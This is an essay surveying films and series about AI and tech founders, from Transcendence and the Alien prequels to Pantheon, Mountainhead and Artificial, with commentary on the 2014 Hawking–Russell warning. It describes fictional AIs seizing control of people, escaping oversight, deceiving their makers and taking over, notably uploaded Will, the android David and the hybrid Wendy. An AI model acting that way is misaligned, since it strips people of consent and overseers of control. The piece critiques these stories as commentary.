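Early in *Transcendence* (2014), which Wally Pfister directed from a script by Jack Paglen, the AI researcher Will Caster becomes software. Daniel Cliff hoped that the Phites would one day do this to him, but Will's upload is the idea of his wife Evelyn, a fellow researcher, who uploads him because he is dying. Over the next two years the uploaded Will becomes powerful enough to change the whole planet, while the people who knew him argue about whether he is still Will.

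### How Will gains power

Will (Johnny Depp) and Evelyn (Rebecca Hall) work in Berkeley on an AI system called PINN. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, notes that they refuse public funding and that Will also looks down on commercial spin-offs, because he cares only about the work. At a conference, with Elon Musk playing himself in the audience, Evelyn presents AI as an answer to social and environmental problems. Will then predicts a machine far more intelligent than people. The writer Vernor Vinge had called this the singularity, but Will calls it "transcendence". Locus' *The Colossus of Northern California* (2014) suggests that this term may be there to explain the film's title. When a man in the audience asks whether he wants to create a god, Will replies that people have always done that. Any danger at this point lies in Will rather than the machine, because he takes the question rather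 lightly, though he shows no wish to rule anyone.

An anti-AI group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) then attacks laboratories across the country, and one of its members shoots Will. He survives the wound, but the bullet contains polonium, a radioactive poison, and he has about a month to live. For a while RIFT is the only obvious danger.

Evelyn takes PINN apart and, with their friend Max Waters, copies Will's mind into its hardware. After Will dies, a voice from the computer asks to be connected to the internet so it can learn and grow. Max says the voice isn't Will and wants to switch the computer off, but Evelyn throws him out. The audience can't tell which of them is right. Before the upload, Will's former mentor, Joseph Tagger, asks PINN to prove that it is self-aware. PINN calls this a difficult question and asks whether he can prove that he is. The uploaded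 Will later gives the same answer, which could be Will repeating an old joke from his laboratory or PINN imitating him.

RIFT breaks into the building, and Evelyn connects Will to the internet just before its members reach the equipment. He makes a fortune on the financial markets, and she uses it to take over Brightwood, a run-down desert town, and build him an underground data centre. A successful company founder might have done much the same, only more slowly. People now fear the machine because nobody outside Brightwood knows how much it can do.

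At Brightwood, Will develops nanotechnology, machines small enough to repair a body from inside. He gives a blind man his sight. A local worker called Martin recovers from a beating and can then lift 800 pounds. But Will can enter the minds of the people he has healed, and he frightens Evelyn by speaking to her through Martin. She also discovers that he has been monitoring her hormones. Finally, his particles spread through wind and water and start to remove pollution, disease and death everywhere. Will seems kinder than Lewis's Filostrato, who wanted to make the dead live whether they wished it or not, but he doesn't ask the world's permission either.

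### Whose takeover is it?

If Will survived the upload, the film shows a human takeover by a man whose machine obeys him perfectly because he is the machine. If he didn't, it shows a loss of control, in which PINN or some new mind uses a dead man's face and his widow's trust. Asking who gives the orders doesn't help here, since the ruler and the machine are the same. Paula Murphy's article for The Conversation places *Transcendence* among the films in which the boundary between human and AI has almost disappeared. Evelyn badly needs to know whether the machine is Will, but Martin perhaps has less reason to care, since he couldn't resist it either way.

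The film also divides the tyrant's motives between husband and wife. Evelyn wants Will to go on living because she loves him. Will has the scientific ambition, and he starts to control people only after his death. Locus describes the uploaded Will as apparently all-knowing, all-powerful, immortal and invulnerable, so he has the standing of a god without having sought it.

Evelyn is therefore the person who actually builds the superhuman mind. Cave and colleagues count her among only seven human women who make AI in their collection of films, and describe how the story plays her down. A fan at the conference asks for "Dr Caster's" autograph, meaning Will, while Evelyn stands next to him. She goes on stage only to introduce his talk. Yet the plot requires her to be skilled enough to rebuild PINN around a human mind. Baum cynically summarises the couple as two people who care more about each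 other than about the rest of the world and will risk all of it to stay together. *Transcendence* is unusual among these stories because neither of them is greedy or cruel, yet they still put everyone else at the mercy of one mind.

### Did he mean well?

By the end Evelyn has joined the FBI, RIFT and Max, who have written a computer virus to destroy Will. She returns to Brightwood carrying it in her body, so that he will take it in when he uploads her. Will, who has printed himself a new human body, knows at once what she is carrying. The attackers shell the site and fatally wound her. RIFT's leader, Bree, threatens to kill Max unless Will accepts the virus. Will has enough power left either to heal Evelyn or to upload the virus, and she asks him to save Max. He uploads the virus, the couple die together, and computer networks fail worldwide. Three years later Max finds that some of Will's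 particles have survived in the Casters' old garden, where a drop of water cleans a puddle of oil. He concludes that Will did everything so that he and Evelyn could be together.

The ending is good evidence that Will cared about more than his own survival, since a machine that didn't would have let Max die. The ending is a much weaker defence of what Will did, because loving his wife and cleaning the rivers don't give him the right to speak through Martin's mouth. Reviewers differ in how they judge him, though both of their views would fit a benevolent dictator. The Lifeboat Foundation's review takes Max's closing praise as grounds for cautious optimism about such a future, whereas Cave and colleagues call the uploaded Will "rampaging" and "dictatorial".

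Baum, who studies global catastrophes, thinks that whether the other characters were right to destroy Will depends on whether the networks ever come back. If they never do, Baum concludes that destroying him was a mistake. People would be stuck on Earth, where they can last about a billion years at most, while a civilisation with computers could settle other planets and last vastly longer. Will was heading in that direction and had so far made people healthier and the environment cleaner. If the networks do return, Baum thinks the shutdown was right, because it gives people time to think harder about the next AI.

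This relies heavily on two years of good behaviour. A machine with worse plans would also have begun by healing the sick, because that is how Will attracted volunteers. Baum counts the healed people as at least as happy as before, but his list of considerations leaves out Will's ability to take them over. More worryingly, he points out that the coalition succeeded only because Will chose to accept the virus, and that Will had gained power fairly slowly compared with the machines many commentators expect. Evelyn's change of mind would have come too late against a faster or less sentimental machine.

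### The extremists who are partly right

RIFT believes that an advanced AI would escape human control, and events at Brightwood support this belief. But as Baum shows, RIFT's violence repeatedly brings about the outcome it fears. If RIFT hadn't shot Will, or had killed him outright, nobody would have uploaded him. Its raid hurries Evelyn into putting him online. Later, RIFT publishes a video of a man with superhuman strength, expecting viewers to be disgusted, but more people come to ask for the same treatment.

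The FBI agent first hunts RIFT and then works with it, remarking that the group would be convenient to blame if things went wrong. Baum takes the plot to suggest that killing researchers can be justified if their work really is dangerous, though he would far prefer persuasion and regulation. The plot supports even that limited claim poorly, because RIFT set off the disaster that proves it right. Some of its members had been students of the researchers they attacked. They might have won over Max, who already had doubts, by arguing with him instead of kidnapping him.

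### What four scientists made of it

*Transcendence* opened in American cinemas on 18 April 2014. That weekend the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. On 1 May, The Independent published a slightly different British version, *Stephen Hawking*, with a headline that credited the warning to Hawking, the most famous of the four.

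The article opens with the film and its stars, and says they make it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Dismissing them, it warns, might be "our worst mistake in history". It describes self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri as early products of a race between companies. It argues that since everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, machines that magnify that intelligence could help to end war, disease and poverty. It also lists dangers, from the nearest to the most distant: autonomous weapons, economic upheaval, and machines that outdo people at everything that matters.

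They give two reasons for that last danger. No law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and a machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design again and again, as the mathematician Irving Good realised in 1965. They imagine such a machine beating the financial markets, inventing faster than researchers, manipulating leaders and building weapons that nobody understands. They write that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". The film combines roughly these two dangers in one character.

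They complained that hardly anyone was preparing. They thought the world was treating AI much as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had only promised to leave the lights on. They named four non-profit institutes as almost the only places doing serious research on the problem.

The article's argument is thin. The fact that physics permits a superintelligence doesn't establish when to expect one or how likely it is to be hostile, and the comparison with aliens assumes that one is coming. Readers who didn't already share the worry had to rely mostly on the authors' reputations. But the main request, that people study the problem before the machines exist, requires only a reasonable chance that they will be built.

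The article takes very little from the film. It uses the film's release date, its stars, its "clashing visions", Will's word for the singularity and the idea of a machine that improves itself. It warns that a real intelligence explosion might go differently. It never mentions uploading, which is the film's premise, or the dying man, his marriage, the nanotechnology or RIFT.

Russell explained part of this omission when he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed the film for Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), a radio segment of 9 May. According to The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014), which drew on those interviews, both men thought the film's central issue was real and its science fairly absurd. Russell found the upload the hardest part to believe, because Will's colleagues attach perhaps 25 electrodes to his scalp and drill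 a little into a brain with trillions of connections. Koch said that scientists could not yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. Both still worried about machines that outgrow human control, and Russell compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists who realised that a chain reaction needs to be controlled.

### A flop with a useful release date

The film did badly. It came fourth on its opening weekend, earning $10.9 million, and went on to take $103 million worldwide, $23 million of it in North America. Its budget was between $100 million and $150 million, and cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, so the studio lost money. On Rotten Tomatoes, 19 percent of 228 reviews were favourable. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gave it 42 out of 100, and audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it a C+.

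Some people did like it. Richard Roeper of the Chicago Sun-Times gave it an A. The blog post *Movie review* considered it one of the best recent science fiction films, and reported that it opened to half-empty cinemas even though people interested in superintelligence had looked forward to it. In his Sight & Sound review, *Transcendence*, Atkinson (2014) called the film a "rickety nightmare of the Now". He ended by predicting that within a few years everyone would have forgotten both it and Spike Jonze's *Her*, a much better-loved film about a man and his operating system.

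At about $8 a ticket, the film's North American takings amount to fewer than three million visits, in a region of roughly 350 million people. More people will have seen it at home, but it probably didn't change public opinion much. No survey seems to have compared viewers' opinions before and after they saw it. Science fiction viewers tend to view mind uploading more favorably, but that doesn't show whether this film affected their views.

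The release of *Transcendence* gave the scientists a reason to write that week and gave editors a reason to publish. The blogger who reposted the first version of their article remarked that Hawking doesn't often co-write opinion pieces, especially ones connected with a blockbuster. A bad film can serve this purpose about as well as a good one, as long as people have heard of it and its premise is close enough to what the experts want to discuss.

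TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said of Hawking that the film "got him thinking". Russell, at least, was concerned before it opened. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), which records a conversation held seven weeks before the release, lists him as an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). When CSER publicised the article, it described Hawking and Tegmark as advisers too. The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest* credits Tegmark with rallying the others. He was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which officially launched on 24 May with Wilczek on the panel (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The article names both organisations among the four working on the problem, but The Independent's author notes mention neither connection. These scientists had a message and new institutions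 to promote, and would very likely have found another occasion to do so without the film.

### How far the article reached

There appear to be no public readership figures for either version. The press covered the article, sometimes carelessly. TechRadar made it a story about Siri. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* summarised it for engineers, and its writer admitted to not having seen the film. Later that year The Humanist's *Can Humanism Survive the Coming Transhumanist Revolution?* discussed uploading in *Transcendence* and then said that Hawking and Tegmark were worried about putting a consciousness onto a computer network, though their article had carefully left uploading out. The film drew attention to the article, but some readers confused its argument with the film's plot.

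The closest available measurement is from Nerlich (2023), who searched a news database for articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, and about 200 in British newspapers. She treats the Independent article as the main event of 2014, but the marked rise in coverage began around 2017, and she thinks advances in machine learning probably caused much of it. Her search is a rough guide to the Independent article's influence because the article uses the phrase "existential risk" only in the name of the Cambridge centre, so a newspaper could have reported the whole warning without appearing in her results.

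By December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the media's excitement to remarks by Musk and Hawking and to a book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and no longer to the film. Hawking had by then repeated his warning in a BBC interview. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes that interview before it mentions the article.

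There is some evidence that warnings of this kind reached governments. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces the impact of statements by prestigious commentators from 2014 to 2018 on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos objects that most of these commentators were not experts in AI, which is true of Hawking and Wilczek but not of Russell. Because the study covers many warnings over several years, it cannot isolate the effect of this one article, let alone that of the film that prompted it.

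Russell has since become more selective about the films that accompany his warnings. In 2017 he made his own with the Future of Life Institute, *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress. He later told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the publication agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator.

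## Company founders who make their own successors: the Alien series and Pantheon

Jack Paglen, who wrote *Transcendence*, also wrote the first draft of Ridley Scott's *Alien: Covenant* (2017). A dying man becomes his own machine in *Transcendence*, while in *Covenant* the man and the machine are separate characters and the machine outlives the man. Two television series, *Alien: Earth* (2025) and the animated *Pantheon* (2022–2023), also feature company founders who create someone they expect to control and then lose to them.

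### Peter Weyland

Audiences met the industrialist Peter Weyland (Guy Pearce) three months before *Prometheus* (2012) opened, in a short publicity film of a talk he gives in 2023. TED, the real conference organiser, lent its name to the film. Filmmaker Magazine's *Ridley Scott Teases Prometheus with TED Talk from the Future* reproduced the talk's mock introduction, which describes a man who has promised the first convincingly humanoid robot by the end of the decade and has clashed with the Vatican over sterilisation by gene therapy. Damon Lindelof, who wrote the talk with Scott, set it in a stadium because he thought a man with such a massive ego would insist on one.

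In the talk, transcribed in American Rhetoric's *Peter Weyland's TED 2023 Address*, Weyland lists human inventions from fire to artificial people and concludes, "We are the gods now." When nothing strikes him down, he takes this as confirmation that he is right. He then complains that laws and ethical guidelines forbid nearly everything worth doing, and says they exist only because their makers were afraid. But fear also motivates many good laws, such as those meant to prevent fires. Weyland never says which fear is mistaken, or what his artificial man might do to anyone.

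*Prometheus* takes place almost seventy years later, when Weyland is very old and seems to be above the law. He pays for an expedition to a distant moon, where two archaeologists hope to find the Engineers, the beings who made humanity, and learn why people exist. Weyland wants the Engineers to extend his life. He is asleep on board, but has let the crew think he is dead. He has also sent along David (Michael Fassbender), an android built by his company. David doesn't age, but Weyland has no way of living in a body like his. In a recorded message, Weyland calls David the closest thing to a son he will ever have, and says that David has no soul.

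David's obedience is hard to judge. After consulting the sleeping Weyland, he reports that Weyland told him to try harder. He then asks Holloway, one of the archaeologists, how far he would go for his answers. Holloway says he would do anything, and David hands him a drink containing a trace of black liquid from the Engineers' base. The liquid makes Holloway so ill that he asks a colleague to kill him. Viewers never learn whether Weyland ordered David to drug anyone. An employer who demands results and doesn't ask about methods can get people killed without giving an unlawful order, so a perfectly loyal David could be as dangerous to Holloway as a rebellious one.

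When the expedition wakes an Engineer and David passes on Weyland's request for more life, the Engineer pulls off David's head and kills Weyland. Nearly everyone else on the expedition also dies, but David can still talk after losing his body.

### The order for tea

*Covenant* opens many years earlier, with what Ferdy on Films (2017) describes as David's first conscious moments as Weyland's creation and tool. The two are in a vast white room with a Steinway piano, a Bugatti chair, a Nativity by Piero della Francesca and Michelangelo's *David*. The android names himself after the statue and plays a passage from Wagner's *Das Rheingold* in which the gods enter their new palace. Then he asks who created Weyland. Weyland replies that all the art in the room is meaningless beside that question, and that the two of them will find the answer together.

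David remarks that Weyland is seeking his creator, while David is already looking at his own. He says that he will serve Weyland, yet Weyland is human, and adds, "You will die. I will not." Weyland responds by telling David to bring him the tea, which is within Weyland's own reach, and repeats the order when David hesitates.

Each of David's remarks is true and courteous, but together they place him above Weyland. He already has what Weyland will spend a fortune looking for, a maker he can question, and he doesn't face the death that drives Weyland's search. He has also pointed out that his service will end. Weyland has built a servant who obeys only him and will outlive him, so his heirs may be unable to control it. He has apparently made no plans for what David should do after his death.

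Weyland responds to the remark by ordering tea, though he could have treated it as a useful warning from a machine that was still being honest with him. Film Colossus' *Literary analysis of Alien: Covenant* interprets the order as a way of putting David back in his place, and David remains subordinate until Weyland dies.

After Weyland's death, David travels to a planet of Engineers with Elizabeth Shaw, the last human survivor of the expedition. He wipes out the inhabitants by releasing the black liquid on them, and later uses Shaw's body in experiments to breed the monsters of the series. When the colony ship *Covenant* arrives about ten years after the expedition vanished, its crew and 2,000 sleeping colonists give him new subjects for his experiments. In an epilogue released only on Blu-ray and transcribed by Film Colossus, he introduces himself to Weyland's old company as the founder's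 son, "following his vision", and describes the liquid as a form of AI. He says that Shaw refused to help him improve her and asks what choice he had, the same excuse Egan's Daniel Cliff gave. David has himself become an AI-building tyrant, with Weyland's ambition but no fear of old age.

### Is David dangerous because he is clever?

In 2017, Ridley Scott told the Associated Press that it "starts to get dangerous" when you use something smarter than yourself. In Den of Geek's *Ridley Scott's Third Alien Prequel Will Focus On David*, he compares an AI that goes wrong to a bomb.

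His own film gives a different explanation. The ship *Covenant* carries a newer android, Walter, also played by Fassbender. Walter tells David that he surpassed the earlier models in every way, but David adds that Walter isn't allowed to create anything, even a simple tune. The makers imposed this limit because David had disturbed people by being too human and thinking for himself. Walter stays loyal, and when he loses a hand protecting a crew member, he puts it down to duty. If intelligence were the whole problem, Walter ought to be worse than David. The differences that matter in the film are David's independence and his contempt for the people who made him.

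Walter's history is also the closest thing to regulation in *Covenant*. The company fixed a fault because customers felt uneasy, apparently without anyone knowing it was lethal. The fix did not affect the David who was already loose, and at the end he takes Walter's place aboard the ship.

Many critics would say that this gives the film too much credit. The BFI's reviewer called it the worst-scripted film in the series and thought David's scheme succeeds only through contrivance, because the humans and both robots are so inept. The ship's captain, for example, tells David that he met the devil as a child, then follows him into a cellar full of eggs and looks inside one at David's invitation. Critics at Large (2017) found David's hubris intriguingly close to Scott's own ego, since both seem blinded by a need to explore the origins of things. John Logan, one of the credited screenwriters, said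 in an interview quoted by Film Colossus that he wanted to write a horror movie while paying homage to the deeper implications of *Prometheus*. The horror depends on careless people, so *Covenant* is a poor guide to how a clever machine would get past careful ones.

### Boy Kavalier

Weyland's company has merged and grown by the time of *Alien: Earth*, which Noah Hawley created for the American channel FX. The series is set in 2120, when five companies control the Earth and the colonised solar system. According to the opening on-screen text, three technologies are in a race for immortality, and the winner will decide which company rules. The three are cyborgs, who are people with mechanical parts; synthetics, which are wholly artificial, like David; and hybrids, which are synthetic bodies that hold a human mind.

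For a rich customer who is afraid of dying, only becoming a hybrid offers a way to go on living, provided that the transfer moves him rather than making a copy that thinks it is him. A cyborg is still partly flesh, and a synthetic may last for ever but was never a living person.

The hybrids belong to Prodigy, whose chief executive, Boy Kavalier (Samuel Blenkin), is the world's youngest trillionaire. The process works only on children, because adult minds are supposedly too rigid to survive it. Kavalier starts with six terminally ill children, whom he takes to a research island called Neverland and renames after characters in *Peter Pan*. The first, Marcy Hermit, becomes Wendy. Her brother Joe, a Prodigy medic, believes she is dead until she finds him in the ruins of a crashed spaceship.

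Kavalier says he began the programme to help humanity compete with artificial intelligence. He also gave Wendy extra abilities because he wanted to make a person smarter than himself, and he seems to want this mostly because he is bored and would like better company. His motive is closer to a wish to be a god than a wish to live forever, since his own mind is presumably too old for the process.

Saving the children's lives didn't make them his property, though he could fairly answer his critics that all six would have died without him. A surgeon who operated on a dying child for free would earn the family's gratitude, but not the right to rename her, hide her from her brother or erase her memories when they became inconvenient. Prodigy does each of these things to at least one of the hybrids. The children also had little choice, since the alternative was death and the man offering a way out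 owned the hospital, the island and the new body.

No government restrains Kavalier, and the law shown in the series is about property. The crashed ship belonged to the rival Weyland-Yutani Corporation and was carrying dangerous alien creatures. When the company's head, Yutani, demands the creatures back at a meeting, Kavalier gets to keep them for six weeks of quarantine and also wins 20 billion dollars in damages. Nobody at the meeting represents the children or the people in the city where the ship crashed. When Joe tries to resign, Kavalier's assistant threatens him with a bill for his new lung and permanent separation from his sister. Companies in this world have already carried out something like a human takeover without using a superintelligence.

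### "Now, we rule"

Kavalier gets the cleverer person he wanted in Wendy, who can enter the island's computer network, shut down its cameras and move the body of his synthetic assistant against its will. She also learns to talk to the aliens, which kill soldiers for her. In the last episode of the first season, she and the surviving hybrids lock Kavalier in a cell with several of his staff. She announces, "Now, we rule," as Yutani's troops approach.

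TVLine's *Alien: Earth Renewed For Season 2 At FX* described this as the hybrids winning their freedom from the man who created them. But Wendy speaks of ruling, not of being free. Her prisoners include Dame Sylvia, the scientist who acted as the children's therapist but also helped tamper with one child's memory. Hawley seems to want viewers to have doubts. In remarks quoted by Bleeding Cool's *Alien: Earth Season 2 Update*, he called her line exhilarating, then compared it to the end of *The Graduate*, in which a runaway couple board a bus and have to start thinking about what comes next.

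In the revolt, Kavalier loses control, though not quite in the way that worries AI researchers, where training produces aims nobody foresaw. Wendy is a girl who has found out what the company did to her friends, and she wants to lock him up, as most people in her position would.

FX ordered a second season of *Alien: Earth* in November 2025. Majumdar (2026) reported in July, in *Huge Game of Thrones Star, Tracey Ullman & More Join Alien: Earth Season 2 Cast*, that production was continuing in London. The season might not appear until the summer of 2027, according to a guess in the ComicBook.com article *2025's Most Underrated Sci-Fi Series Finally Reveals Season 2 Footage*. The first season ends with the hybrids in control of the island, and the series has not yet shown how well they will govern it.

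### Stephen Holstrom

Craig Silverstein based *Pantheon* on short stories by Ken Liu, in which uploaded people are usually victims first. Stephen Holstrom is dead when the series begins, and his company, Logorhythms, is carrying on without him. The company can upload a person with a scan that destroys the brain. David Kim, an engineer there, agreed to this because he was dying. The company let his family think the upload had failed and secretly kept his mind running as a worker. His teenage daughter, Maddie, discovers the truth when somebody starts sending her messages in emoji.

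In Pantheon, a rival of Logorhythms has one of its own engineers, Vinod Chanda, kidnapped in Mumbai and scanned. He wakes in a simulated office, where he is expected to work. Weyland was driven by an obsession with his own death, but an ordinary greedy manager with a deadline has good reason to want uploads, because they need no salary or sleep and can't go home.

The uploads, however, deteriorate as they run, and faster the harder they work, so uploading can't keep Holstrom or anyone else alive forever. The company decides that only a mind like his could solve the problem, and raises a clone of him.

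The clone, Caspian Keyes, thinks he is a gifted boy with a brutal father. His parents are company employees who act out scenes modelled on Holstrom's childhood, in the hope that the same genes and the same unhappiness will produce the same genius. His girlfriend is part of the arrangement too. The scheme is flawed because Logorhythms needs someone who thinks like Holstrom but does what the company wants, and Holstrom did not take orders. The upbringing also gives Caspian good reason to hate the people responsible for it.

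In the second season Holstrom returns as an upload. He wants all of humanity to give up their bodies and join him, and he won't wait for their consent. Lewis's Filostrato had much the same plan, but with tubes and chemicals instead of computers. Holstrom has all three of the tyrant's motives, since he wants to live for ever, to decide what the species will become and to overrule anybody who objects. Governments do little to restrain him or his competitors, because they see uploads largely as weapons and want their own. Caspian, the boy the company made to rescue Holstrom's project, turns against him and helps to defeat him.

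### What the extra hours allow

*Pantheon*'s sixteen episodes run for about eleven hours, and the first season of *Alien: Earth* runs for about seven. Weyland appears only briefly in two films of two hours each. The BFI's reviewer complained that *Covenant* barely establishes its characters' names, and its victims mostly exist to be killed.

Hawley has time to show how different members of staff respond to an order. When one of the hybrids, Nibs, becomes disturbed, Kavalier's assistant demands that the scientists reset her memory to a point before the crash. Dame Sylvia reluctantly accepts. Her husband Arthur refuses, loses his job and has until the end of the day to leave the island. The company alters Nibs's memory anyway, but while Arthur is packing he switches off Wendy's tracking device and gives Joe the code for a boat. He dies soon afterwards, when one of the boys shuts him in a laboratory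 with an alien. Egan gave Julie Dehghani, who turned down Cliff's offer, a single scene. Arthur's longer story shows what somebody who already works for the company might lose by refusing, and how much he can still do before leaving.

A founder may attack a rival as well as using it to excuse his hurry. The fifth episode reveals that the rival's spaceship crashed because its engineer, Petrovich, sabotaged it. Kavalier had bribed him with the promise of a hybrid body, the kind of immortality the companies are racing to develop, and the crew die as a result. The process doesn't work on adults, so Kavalier either expected to improve it in time or was cheating Petrovich.

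The series also has time to develop its victims as characters, which a film probably would not. One of the hybrid boys rejects the name Tootles and calls himself Isaac, after Isaac Newton, because he has come to enjoy laboratory work. Two episodes later, an alien insect dissolves him with acid while he is feeding the specimens. Kavalier's indifference disgusts Wendy and helps persuade her to leave.

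Silverstein instead uses the time to continue the story past Holstrom's defeat, where a two-hour film about him would almost certainly have ended. *Pantheon* jumps ahead about twenty years, to a society that has to share its world with uploads, and then many thousands of years. Maddie, a bullied schoolgirl in the first episode, ends up running simulated worlds in search of the people she has lost. She has more power than Holstrom ever had, and something like Cliff's position over the Phites, although she got there through grief.

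Series reach fewer people at a time. *Prometheus* took 403 million dollars in cinemas, while the first-season episodes of *Alien: Earth* each drew between about 360,000 and 590,000 American viewers on FX, excluding streaming. The business of making sequels also affects who wins. Shortly before *Covenant* opened, Scott offered to "keep cranking it for another six", as quoted in SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film. Hawley told Deadline, in the interview that Bleeding Cool summarised, that his series could continue for as long as the costs and the audience allowed. David and Wendy both end their stories in charge, with their enemies asleep, locked up or on the way. Those endings leave room for another instalment, and a viewer shouldn't take them as a considered forecast that the machine will win.

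## Tech founders as villains in the films of 2025 and 2026

Peter Weyland and Boy Kavalier live many decades from now, but the four tycoons in *Mountainhead*, which Jesse Armstrong wrote and directed for HBO, live in the present. The main characters in Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* are real people. Neither film contains a superhuman AI, but the men in both expect to have one soon and do considerable damage while they wait.

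### A weekend at Mountainhead

HBO first showed *Mountainhead* on 31 May 2025. In the film, three of the richest men in the world join a friend at his new house in the Utah mountains to play poker. The friend, Hugo (Jason Schwartzman), has only $521 million, so the others have given him a nickname derived from "soup kitchen".

Venis (Cory Michael Smith) owns Traam, a social network with four billion users, and has just added AI tools that let anyone make convincing fake videos. During the weekend, the men read on their phones that the fakes have set off violence across Asia. Jeff (Ramy Youssef) runs the world's leading AI company. Venis wants to buy Jeff's software, which can detect the fakes, but its value rises as the violence gets worse.

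Randall (Steve Carell), an older investor who backed Traam early, has just learned that his cancer is incurable and refuses to accept it. He hopes to have his mind uploaded before he dies. Ven lets him think this could happen in time if Ven gets Jeff's AI. Ven also wants to move beyond being human, and at one point shouts that he just wants to "get us transhuman".

The tech founders in *Mountainhead* arrive at the idea of ruling almost by accident. They consider buying a country, then staging a coup in the United States, which one of them calls "a pretty big enchilada". Coyle, in *‘Succession’ Creator Goes After Tech Oligarchs in Delicious Satire, ‘Mountainhead’*, compares them to children playing the board game Risk. When the president phones about the crisis, they are unfazed.

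Jeff is the only one with doubts. He tells Randall he wants Ven removed, and Randall, who needs Ven for his upload, persuades the other two to kill Jeff for the sake of humanity's future. After several failed attempts, they trap him in the sauna and pour petrol around it. He saves himself by agreeing to sell Ven his company, and by the next morning they are making deals again.

### Would-be rulers who can't manage a murder

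Armstrong's tycoons are less capable than Egan's Daniel Cliff, who was unstable but did breed an intelligent species. They talk as if they could run the world, yet they can't kill an unarmed friend in an isolated house, and much of the comedy comes from the gap between their talk and their ability.

Their incompetence doesn't make them harmless, because the deaths in the film come from a product already on the market. Ven has no plan to start a war in Asia, but he has released a feature that his users like and won't withdraw it. This resembles a car maker refusing to recall a car with bad brakes. It is not loss of control, since the software makes exactly the videos that people ask for, and it is not human takeover, since nobody gains power over the countries that are burning.

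The film is reassuring about a coup only as long as the technology these men are building doesn't work very well. After watching three of them fail to overpower Jeff, a viewer could reasonably conclude that such men will never overpower an army and seize a government. But they lack people who will do the job for them, and obedient AI could take those people's place.

Coyle, reviewing for the Associated Press, loved the film and called it "a frightfully credible comedy about the delusions of tech utopianism". In *Mountainhead Is a Shallow Satire of Tech Billionaires*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Suderman (2025) thought the film failed to understand its subject and lacked the sympathy that Armstrong had shown the media family in his series *Succession*. In his view, the script treats the four main characters as dorks who got lucky and decided they were gods, whereas real tech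 billionaires have much more conviction and are much stranger.

Suderman's complaint matters to anyone who wants the film to serve as a warning. A man who sincerely believes he is saving the species would be harder to bribe or frighten than Ven, and viewers who expect a buffoon might not recognise him. Readers of Egan's story made a similar complaint about Cliff. But Suderman underrates Randall, whose cancer he treats as a token attempt at depth. Randall's fear of dying is ordinary and understandable, and it turns him into a would-be murderer.

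Some writers still imagine grander schemes. *The Upgrade* (2026), a novel by Henry Blodget, the former Wall Street analyst who co-founded Business Insider, features a plan to gain immortality and dominance through AI. Filostrato combined the same two hopes in C. S. Lewis's *That Hideous Strength* (1945).

### What Artificial dramatises

*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. Its distributor, Neon, plans a limited American release on 25 December and a wider one in January, so few people apart from critics and festival audiences have seen it yet.

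The script, by the former *Saturday Night Live* writer Simon Rich, is about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its hero is Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov), who became the company's chief scientist. In 2003 he turns up at the Toronto office of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance), convinced that he will live to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as well as a person. The two later sell their start-up to Google for $44 million. Sutskever wants to go faster than Hinton thinks wise, and to do so he needs money, which Sam Altman (Andrew Garfield) and Elon Musk (Ike Barinholtz) have.

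Musk leaves in the film because progress is too slow, though in reality he fell out with the other founders over control of the company. According to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*, Sutskever realises too late that Altman is gathering power, selling the invention and ignoring warning signs. He persuades the board to replace Altman with Mira Murati (Monica Barbaro), the chief technology officer. The real board did this in November 2023, but Altman was back within five days.

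*Artificial* divides the tyrant's motives between two men, as *R.U.R.* divided them among several. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* describes a Sutskever who believes that powerful programs can end hunger, illness and even death. He is the most honest person in the story, and he has no wish to govern anybody. Altman wants to be first and to be in charge. In the trailer he predicts that countries will fall and industries will collapse, and adds, "we get to be the ones to shepherd people into this new world".

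Guadagnino shows ambition mostly as appetite. According to TheWrap, the characters are nearly always eating, and the camera lingers on the mess that service workers have to clean up. He films Altman's and Musk's people at a party like predators in a nature documentary, and Altman likes to take hold of others by the back of the neck. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) says the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama".

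The danger in the film therefore comes from people who could have slowed Altman down but failed to. Hinton advises patience. OpenAI's non-profit status is supposed to keep it honest, and its board has the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. The board's defeat is the most worrying part of the story for anyone who fears human takeover, and Rich took it from real events. It was still far from a coup, since Altman returned because employees and investors demanded it.

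### Critics and the people portrayed

Most of these reviewers liked *Artificial*, with reservations. TheWrap praised it for being clear about its message but found it sometimes clumsily didactic. The A.V. Club gave it a B and described Garfield's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain. The Daily Beast admired Borisov but thought Barinholtz's Musk, with his cartoonish faces and clownish gestures, spoiled the viewer's immersion whenever he appeared.

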